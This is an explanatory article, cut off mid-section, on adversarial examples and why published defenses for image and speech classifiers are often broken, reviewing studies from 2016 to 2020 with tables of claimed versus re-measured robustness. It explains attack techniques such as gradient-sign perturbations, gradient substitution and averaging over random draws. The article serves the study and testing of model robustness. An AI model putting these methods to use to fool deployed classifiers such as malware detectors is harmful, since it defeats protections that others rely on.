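# How often published adversarial defenses fail, and why flawed ones get published

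## What a defense claims and what counts as breaking it

Machine learning models that do well on ordinary data can fail badly on data that someone has altered to make them fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they call a method meant to keep the model working on such inputs a defense. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, but malware detectors, translation systems and language models have the same weakness. Researchers have proposed large numbers of defenses for more than a decade, and throughout that time others have shown that many of them fail. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which attacks tailored to each new defense break it.

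Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet labeled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

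The attack chooses the shifts using the gradient of the model's loss $J$, a number measuring how wrong the answer is. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that makes the answer worse, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. The full change is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model just adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. The attack then moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$, and a photograph has many pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a model can withstand noise and still fail against a chosen change.

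### The terms of a claim

A claim that a defense is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense itself. It argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute.

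In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. For example, someone who writes malware needs a detector to label it harmless. Other attackers will accept any wrong answer.

The limit on an attacker's changes is usually a perturbation budget, written ε. For images, the most common rule lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε (an $\ell_\infty$ limit). On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, is 8, which becomes 0.031 when pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some limit is necessary because, on the rescaled range, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a solid gray square, and then no classifier can do better than guess. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an earlier paper had nonetheless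 reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Some problems call for a limit other than the size of the change. For malware, the altered program must still do its harm.

Most of the defenses relevant here are claimed to be robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and how the defense works. If the defense draws random numbers while it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. Cryptographers have long assumed a similarly well-informed attacker, publishing the algorithm and keeping only the key secret.

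*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone with the model can try to disprove it.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behavior that the defense should prevent. When any wrong answer counts as a success, the two figures add up to nearly 100%. For targeted attacks the sum can be well below 100%, because an attempt that misses its chosen label may still cause another error. The figures also depend on which images are counted, and some authors include only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. A defense usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs too.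 The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues defended scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

### Why a good score is only an upper bound

An ordinary accuracy test measures how often a model is right on a sample of pictures it has not seen. The result is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on pictures of that kind, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

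A defense test has to estimate how the model does on the worst input that the attacker could choose, and nobody can search all the allowed inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difference in two formulas:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big],\qquad \hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(x)),y)\big].$$

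Here $m_\theta$ is the model, $y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the loss, and $N_\epsilon(x)$ the set of inputs within the budget around $x$. $L$ is what a defender cares about, and $\hat L$ is what papers report, measured with one particular attack $f$. Since $f(x)$ is just one of the allowed inputs, its loss cannot exceed the maximum, so $\hat L$ is never larger than $L$. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack. Testing on ten times as many images gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under $f$, but doesn't bring it closer to accuracy under the best attack.

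Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not have to find it by chance.

Mądry and colleagues show the effect on a defense that has held up well. Their method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. At a budget of 8, their CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against the one-step attack from the panda example. On the same network at the same budget, an attack that takes seven smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each, lowered its accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues claimed the lowest figure.

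For other models the gap is very large. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that was 94.9% accurate against a one-step attack and 6.1% accurate against a twenty-step attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network trained only on one-step examples can overfit to them and gain no resistance to stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defenses and found similar drops in accuracy, as the table shows.

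| Model | Data and budget | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.1% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained digit classifier | MNIST, 0.2 | 94.9% | 6.1% | *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" the picture first | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
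| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |

Reporting a model's average accuracy separately for each attack can overstate its robustness. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30. Its accuracy is 70% against each attack but 40% against an attacker who tries both. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to count a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it.

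A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on a defense's true robustness. Certified defenses use such proofs to guarantee that, for a given set of inputs, no change within a certain size limit can alter the model's answer. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that these limits are typically smaller than changes people already cannot see. The evidence for any other defense is a list of failed attacks, and its value depends on how hard someone tried to break the defense.

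### Static tests, adaptive attacks and masked gradients

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of known attacks, often with default settings, regardless of how the defense works. Researchers tuned those attacks against earlier models, so the attacks may fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test necessary but "of very limited utility" on its own.

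An adaptive attack is designed after a defense is complete, with knowledge of its details. The researchers who proposed the random resizing and padding defense in the table attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. (They allowed a larger budget than Uesato and colleagues, who used a different method and also reduced accuracy to near zero.) Researchers now normally run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but the results are less conclusive than one might hope. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it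 to their own.

Gradient masking is the most common reason a weak test makes a defense look strong. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defense that makes the gradient useless stops the search without removing the adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, a step that gradients cannot pass through. The original paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. It also reported that adversarial examples built on a separate model, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%. That was a warning sign, because an attacker with less information should never do better. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the blocked step when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. They call masking caused by a defense's design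 "obfuscated gradients."

### Breaks, partial breaks and narrowed claims

A break shows that a defense gives far less protection than its authors claimed, within the threat model they stated. For example, if a paper claims robustness up to a certain total change across the picture, and an attacker succeeds by using a different measure of change, Carlini and colleagues consider the result useful research but not a break.

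The guided denoiser is a borderline case. Its fall from 75% to 0% refutes any claim of white-box robustness. But Uesato and colleagues also list it as an example of real progress against attackers who cannot see the model, and their white-box result does not refute that narrower claim.

In a full break, the defended model does no better than it would without the defense. A partial break removes only some of the protection. Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from an image generator before classifying it; their attack succeeded 45% of the time. A full break doesn't require accuracy to fall to zero, because many defenses combine a new idea with adversarial training, which provides some protection by itself. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training still scored 30% after the attack, but this was a full break because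 adversarial training alone scored 47% at the same budget, which means the encoding had made the model less robust.

Even a full break is stronger evidence against a paper's claims than against its underlying idea. Tramèr and colleagues take care not to claim that the techniques they defeated have no merit, since a better version might help. But a break does replace the reported accuracy under attack. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack brought the model down to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want everyone afterwards to cite 80%.

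Authors sometimes respond to an attack by narrowing their claim, saying that they meant a weaker attacker or a smaller purpose. Researchers who had proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense, although their paper had argued that it was hard to evade. Withdrawing a claim means stating publicly that the result no longer stands. Acknowledging an attack privately falls short of that because it leaves the published abstract unchanged. Nearly all the teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues defeated agreed privately that the attacks worked.

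### How many, how far, how soon

People who say that defenses "usually fail" may mean different things. One possible meaning is the failure rate, which is the share of a defined set of defenses that re-evaluation breaks. This rate depends on which defenses are in the set and whether partial breaks count. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and partially circumvented a seventh, so the failure rate could be reported as six ninths or seven ninths.

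Whether a defense is broken is a separate question from how far its accuracy falls under attack. Cascade adversarial training, one of the two survivors, counts as unbroken because it claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, which attackers could not meaningfully reduce. A defense that claimed 90% and delivered 60% would count as broken, though it would be far more useful. Failure rates therefore measure how often claims are wrong, rather than how well defenses protect. The size of a fall also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the reported accuracy. PixelDefend lost at least 65 percentage points and random resizing about 35, but each lost nearly all the accuracy it had reported.

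The speed of a break can mean the calendar time between publication and a public break, or the hours of work the break took. A defense may go unbroken for years because nobody has tried to break it, so working hours are a better measure of difficulty. But they also include work other than the attack itself. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR defenses, re-implementing them took five times as long as attacking them.

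## The first re-evaluations, 2016 to 2018

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the 2016 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. They tested it with an attack their group had published earlier, which alters a few pixels completely. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the defense cut the attack's success rate to 0.45%, and the attack had to change 14% of the pixels on average instead of 2%. Within the year, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified version of the attack succeeded on 96.4% of the images.

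The defense works on the last step of the classifier, called the softmax, which turns a raw score $Z_i$ for each category into a probability:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, then trained a second at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities (for example, 80% a seven and 20% a one) as labels. They then ran the second network at temperature 1. They expected the softer labels to reduce overfitting.

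Defensive distillation divides a network's scores by $T$ during training, so the network learns to produce scores about $T$ times larger. At $T=100$, the average sum of the scores' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. Papernot's attack chose pixels by their effect on these raw scores and treated every change in a score as equally important, although the changes can have very different effects after the softmax. A score that rises from −100 to −90 still gives a probability of practically zero, whereas a top score that falls from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The attack could therefore reject a useful pixel because it also moved a score that made no difference. This flaw was mild on ordinary networks, but distillation made it worse by enlarging the scores.

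Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again, followed the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Their attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average and worked at every temperature they tried from 1 to 100. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time, so distillation had added no protection, although they note that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

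Papernot's group told Carlini and Wagner privately that its attack on distilled networks had used the gradient of the probabilities, not of the raw scores as the published description said. Carlini and Wagner replied that this changed none of their results. The raw scores of distilled networks are so large that the gradient of the probabilities shrinks to almost nothing, so that version of the attack gets stuck too.

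### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

The distillation break covered only one defense, which two researchers had chosen to attack, so it did not show how common such failures were. By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In the next study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the first seven papers that proposed such detectors, which contained ten methods in total. They chose the papers by date, not by how weak they looked.

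They considered three attackers: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained parameters. They used their own iterative attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and measured how much larger that change had to be once the detector was in place. The study therefore does not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget.

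Six of the ten methods did much worse than believed even against the attacker who was unaware of them. One detector read the inner layers of the classifier and caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary pictures. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten:

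| Detection method | What remained of it |
|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Change 10% larger on digits, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Separate detector network | About the same |
| Detector reading inner layers | Change 34% larger on CIFAR-10, still invisible |
| Principal components of the picture | Nothing on CIFAR-10; on digits it relied on a quirk of the data |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
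| Principal components of inner layers | Fails even against the unaware attacker |
| Statistical test on sets of pictures | Missed a set of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Density of inner-layer values | Change 86% larger on digits, nothing on CIFAR-10 |
| Random dropout of neurons | Change about five times larger on CIFAR-10, still invisible |
| Blurring the picture first | Nothing |

The detector worked on the digits because of a quirk in the data. Principal component analysis describes each picture as a weighted mix of standard patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the data. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the last patterns, and the detector looked for that. Those patterns correspond almost entirely to the border pixels, which are blank in nearly every ordinary digit because the dataset's creators centered each one in a larger frame. The attack had left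 faint marks in that border. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no blank border, and the difference disappeared there.

Dropout held up best of the ten defenses. The method runs the classifier many times, switching off neurons at random, and rejects a picture if the answers disagree. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the attack that had beaten the other detectors. Researchers testing their own defense might reasonably have stopped there and reported the 60%. Carlini and Wagner found that the function they were minimizing was badly scaled, and replaced it with one averaged over several fixed random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still call dropout the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken", since it made an informed attack about as hard as one without the model's parameters. The result is best counted as a partial break.

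The study's main weakness is that the attackers tested their own re-implementations of seven of the ten methods, because the teams behind them did not release code even when asked. The detector on inner layers was very hard to train, and the original may have been better. The paper thanks researchers from four of the seven teams for discussing their defenses but doesn't record what they said.

### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

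After these breaks, defense authors began routinely testing against strong iterative attacks, and a new group of defenses seemed to withstand them. Several appeared at ICLR 2018, which accepted 337 papers according to ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*, an index of machine learning proceedings. In a talk on their study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers among them and excluded four as outside the study's scope, which was whether a defense withstands an informed attacker in practice. Their paper explains three of the exclusions. Two defenses had mathematical proofs of robustness, and one claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Only four of the remaining nine had complete public code when the study was written.

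The conference announced its acceptances on January 29, 2018, and Athalye and colleagues posted the first version of their paper three days later, on February 1. The submissions had been public on the conference's reviewing site since the previous autumn, so the paper appeared about three months after the defenses were first published. The first version covered eight defenses and claimed to have circumvented seven. The final version, presented at ICML that July, added cascade adversarial training and counted Defense-GAN as only partly broken.

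Seven of the nine defenses masked their gradients, in different ways. Some, such as thermometer encoding, included a step with no usable gradient. Others made random choices while running, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN first cleaned the picture through a long chain of computations, and a gradient passed back through such a chain shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use.

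Most of these designs have an ordinary classifier $f$ behind a cleaning step $g$ that is meant to leave the picture looking the same, so $g(x)\approx x$. Athalye and colleagues used that property against the defense:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) attacked defenses that clean the image before classifying it. It ran the image through the cleaning step as usual, then computed the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many small steps. Against randomized defenses, it averaged the gradient over random draws, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

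The table gives accuracy under attack as each paper claimed it, in the form Athalye and colleagues quote, and as they measured it.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Claimed | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | No usable gradient | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | No usable gradient, some also random | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
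| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Misleading gradient | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | No accuracy; its authors' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Not quoted | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 0.005 | over 95% for its strongest model | 55% |
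| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | Not meaningfully lower |

The 46% for PixelDefend comes from the original paper, which used an ordinarily trained classifier. Uesato and colleagues measured the defense's drop from a higher starting point, 75%.

The six defenses that were fully broken had been tested in different ways. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons and is more likely to switch off the least active ones, had been tested only against a one-step attack that used a single random draw. Averaging over ten draws at each step broke it. *PixelDefend* considered an attack through the whole system but dismissed it as too difficult and too computationally demanding. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new attack for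 its own defense and reported accuracy "under the strongest known white-box attack". The problem was that the defense's designers had also designed its hardest test. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed accuracy with that attack, then lowered it with a better one.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They showed that its image generator can produce adversarial examples, which the defense would leave unchanged if it always found the generator's closest match to its input. In practice, it finds the match by an approximate search, which shifts the image away from the adversarial one, so this attack failed. A second attack, using the gradient substitution described above, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection may come more from the inaccuracy of the search than from the idea behind the defense.

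### Why two held

Both survivors were forms of adversarial training, and both teams had tested their models against strong iterative attacks before making any claim. Cascade adversarial training claimed only the low accuracy it had shown under a strong attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored over 70% at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of either defense, but they note that adversarial training is hard to do on ImageNet and gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

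They also list four checks for masked gradients, all of which the Mądry defense passed:

- An attack that takes many steps should beat an attack that takes one.
- An attacker who sees the model should do better than one who does not.
- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed.
- Random search should not turn up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

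In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed checks for masked gradients, and every gradient-masking defense they knew of failed at least one. Other defenses besides thermometer encoding had warning signs in their original papers. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, because it can change the picture into anything, but "Defense-GAN" reported that such an attack fooled its strongest model less than 5% of the time. "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality," which proposed a detector based on how a picture's distances to its neighbors are distributed, reported that an attack with no size limit never succeeded. Readers and reviewers could have suspected these results without running new experiments.

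When asked whether obfuscated gradients were merely the gradient masking known since defensive distillation, Athalye and colleagues said no, arguing that otherwise seven of nine defenses would not have relied on them. In a 2019 talk on the field's progress, Carlini likewise said that researchers had learned about gradient masking from the 2016 defenses and about obfuscated gradients from the ICLR 2018 defenses. The attack techniques were new, but Athalye and colleagues' argument is weak, since people often repeat a known mistake in a form they don't recognize.

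### The defense authors' replies

The study records replies from two defense teams, and neither disputes the measured accuracy. The team behind the input transformations, which include JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones, suggested that the defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the rebuilding worked, which is a narrower claim than the one tested. The local intrinsic dimensionality team said that its detector was not meant as a defense. Athalye and colleagues kept the paper in their study. Their attack took no account of the detector, yet the detector passed 97% of the attacked pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Without this paper, the count would be five full breaks and one partial break among eight defenses.

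They also thank members of five of the seven affected teams for discussing the defenses with them, and say they showed their results to the researchers who wrote the papers. In the same talk, they admit they might have made mistakes and point to their public code so others can check.

### What makes this study better evidence than the others

Athalye and colleagues tested every paper in scope at one conference, breaking seven defenses and failing to break two. This result can be read as a failure rate because the conference's reviewers had chosen the papers and the attackers also reported the defenses they could not break. A list of breaks of single defenses cannot show how many defenses would have held, since each attacker may have chosen a defense that looked weak. The chart in a later talk, Carlini (2019), *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*,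 shows seven defenses as broken, including Defense-GAN, and two as correct.

Carlini describes a "serious effort to evaluate" in the defense papers and estimates that most of them spent about half their length on evaluation. The papers had also passed review at a selective conference, so the failure rate among all the defenses written that year was probably at least as high.

Several of the study's choices made the attackers' job harder. For random defenses, they tried counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, and still reduced accuracy to 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for stochastic activation pruning. On ImageNet, they had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random. Other choices are easier to criticize. They broke the five input transformations separately but did not test them in combination, reasoning that several weak defenses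 together are usually not much stronger than the best of them. They usually did not test the broken defenses together with adversarial training. They also attacked PixelDefend using a related image model instead of the original, because a trained copy of the related model was available.

A stronger objection is that nine papers from one year are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and that one shared flaw accounts for all seven failures. If that flaw was common only for a short time, the failure rate should have dropped once researchers knew how to look for it.

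## The thirteen defenses re-attacked in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose creators tested them against an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, but he and his three co-authors spent two months attacking thirteen defenses and circumvented every one.

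### Choosing the thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues used two criteria to choose defenses. Each defense had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, which meant that independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. It also had to illustrate some concept clearly. If two defenses used the same idea, or looked likely to fail in the same situations, the team chose only one. They report on every defense they selected, so they did not leave any out for withstanding their attacks.

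All thirteen defenses failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the field because they weren't a random sample. If they had been, the result would have implied, at 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defenses fail. The abstract of the first version, from February 2020, describes them as "chosen for illustrative and pedagogical purposes." Some looked weak from the start. One paper proposed compressing each picture with a Fourier transform and had no adaptive test, and the attackers expected to break it easily. But they picked asymmetrical adversarial training partly because its authors "seemed to have done everything right", and they initially believed it would survive. Earlier results also influenced later choices. After one defense made of several networks failed, they added a second to see whether it would do better, and then a third.

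It is therefore hard to say whether the set was weaker or stronger than average. NeurIPS reviewers raised the choice of defenses as a concern before recommending Tramèr and colleagues' paper for acceptance. The study does show that a defense can undergo an adaptive test by its own authors, pass review at a top conference, and still have a badly wrong accuracy figure.

### Better tests, same outcome

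By Carlini's count, only three of the thirteen papers did not try an adaptive attack. Going by the study's descriptions, the count could be four if EMPIR is included. That paper did not discuss adaptive attacks, but it did approximate the gradient through the steps that blocked it. All thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request.

The table gives the results. The claims are those that Tramèr and colleagues quote, and percentages are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise.

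| Defense | How it works | Data and budget | Claimed | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detector: adds noise and compares the scores | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | Models how each category produces pictures | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Not quoted | 1% |
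| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the picture first | MNIST, number of changed pixels | Over 75% at 55 pixels | Median of 14.8 pixels fools it (15 with no defense) |
| Rethinking softmax cross entropy | Trains with a different loss | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Several networks spell out a code for each category | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57.4% | Under 5% |
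| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about wrong answers | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Three networks with different numerical precision vote | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Speech detector: compares transcripts of part and whole | Audio, no limit | Authors' attack often failed | 100% attack success |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blends the picture with random others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% (42.5% without it) |
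| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the picture | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | One trained detector per category | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detector: tests noise and distance to a wrong answer | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Not quoted in this form | Under 1% |

Most of these attacks broke the defense completely, but the attack on ME-Net only partly succeeded. Even after removing the pixel deletion, the attackers could not reduce the underlying classifier's accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged pictures had made it somewhat robust.

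Several teams had also combined their idea with adversarial training, and some of the combinations were worse than adversarial training alone. ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%. The combination probably did worse because the team had trained the model against too weak an attack.

Carlini was concerned that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones. He was most worried that the papers argued at length that their defenses were not just making the attacker's search fail, when "in all cases, they are." The study supports a weaker claim. Gradient masking explains several of the breaks, including k-Winners Take All, whose designers masked the gradient on purpose. But Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign of it in ensemble diversity or in asymmetrical adversarial training.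 Separately, they point out that some authors had their attack maximize a quantity that did not measure the attacker's success, so even a perfect search could fail.

### Error-correcting codes: a masked gradient that the authors had ruled out

An ordinary classifier has one output per category, ideally 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. The ideal outputs for any two categories differ in only two places, so an attacker who shifts one or two outputs can change the result. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami adapted a method from communications engineering, where messages are sent as long codes so that a few errors do not turn one message into another. They gave each category a code of, for example, 32 signs, each +1 or −1, chosen so that any two codes differ in 16 places. Four separate networks each produced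 eight of the signs, which made it less likely that one change to the picture would cause errors in all four at once.

The classifier then picks the category whose code best matches the outputs. With $z$ for the networks' raw outputs and $C_k$ for the code of category $k$, the probability of that category is

$$p(k)=\frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)},$$

where the tanh function squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1.

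Verma and Swami tested this with a standard multi-step gradient attack and full access to the model. At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the 32-sign version was 57.4% accurate. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% in the same test, although it had about 17 times as many parameters. The new defense also needed no adversarial training and was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, so it appeared to give more protection with almost no drawbacks.

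They ruled out gradient masking because the design used only standard network components and because a plot showed accuracy dropping as the budget grew. They called the plot "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness and cited the 2019 evaluation guidelines in support.

The plot in fact supported the opposite conclusion. It showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture solid gray, which should reduce accuracy to about 10%, the rate from guessing among ten categories. Verma and Swami themselves mention the gray picture as the reason for the drop in accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40% as proof that the attack had missed changes that had to exist.

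They found the cause in the code that computed the loss. After tanh, it took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm. Some of these steps cancel out on paper, since the logarithm of an exponential gives back the original number. But a computer rounds at each step, and with very large or very small values the rounding can destroy the gradient. The masking came from this arithmetic, not from the network's layers, which were standard, as Verma and Swami had argued.

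Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the logarithm and used a loss that compares the raw scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, restarted each attempt from five random points, and counted a success if any step fooled the model. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The paper had appeared at NeurIPS 2019 with the plot in it. The meta-review, a short statement explaining the acceptance, describes the CIFAR-10 results as "very promising" and includes a request for one correction, about who gets credit for a mathematical bound. It records no concern about masked gradients, though individual reviewers may have asked about them.

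### Ensemble diversity: an attack that stopped too early

Attackers can often fool several networks with the same altered picture, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Tianyu Pang and four colleagues tried to make three networks agree on the right answer and disagree on the wrong ones. Given a picture of a dog, one network's next guesses might be car, frog and ship, while another's might be plane, truck and cat. An altered picture that pushed the first network toward "ship" would then be less likely to do the same to the second.

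To measure the disagreement, they removed the right answer's probability from each network's output and rescaled the list of remaining probabilities to unit length. They defined diversity as $\det(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M)$, where the columns of $\tilde M$ are these lists. It is 1, its maximum, when no two lists give probability to the same wrong answer, and 0 when one list is a linear combination of the others. Training rewarded high diversity and a more even spread of probability in the averaged prediction.

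Pang's team ran seven attacks with full access to the model. Against the standard multi-step attack at a perturbation budget of 0.01, the diverse networks were 48.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble with ordinary training.

The attack started each pixel at a random point within the allowed range, then took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Together the steps could move a pixel by at most the full budget, which is half the width of that range, so a pixel that started near one edge could never reach the other. Three of the seven attacks were close variants of one another with the same settings, so their agreement added little evidence.

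Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the diverse ensemble seemed to beat an adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, which they thought unlikely. Their comparison is flawed because the two figures come from different attacks. Under one attack, the ensemble scored 30.4% and the adversarially trained model scored 32.8%. Under the other, the ensemble scored 31.0% and the adversarially trained model scored 27.8%. So the ensemble's suspicious lead appeared under only one of the two attacks.

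Their main result doesn't depend on that comparison. They took the team's own trained networks and test code and changed only the settings of the attack:

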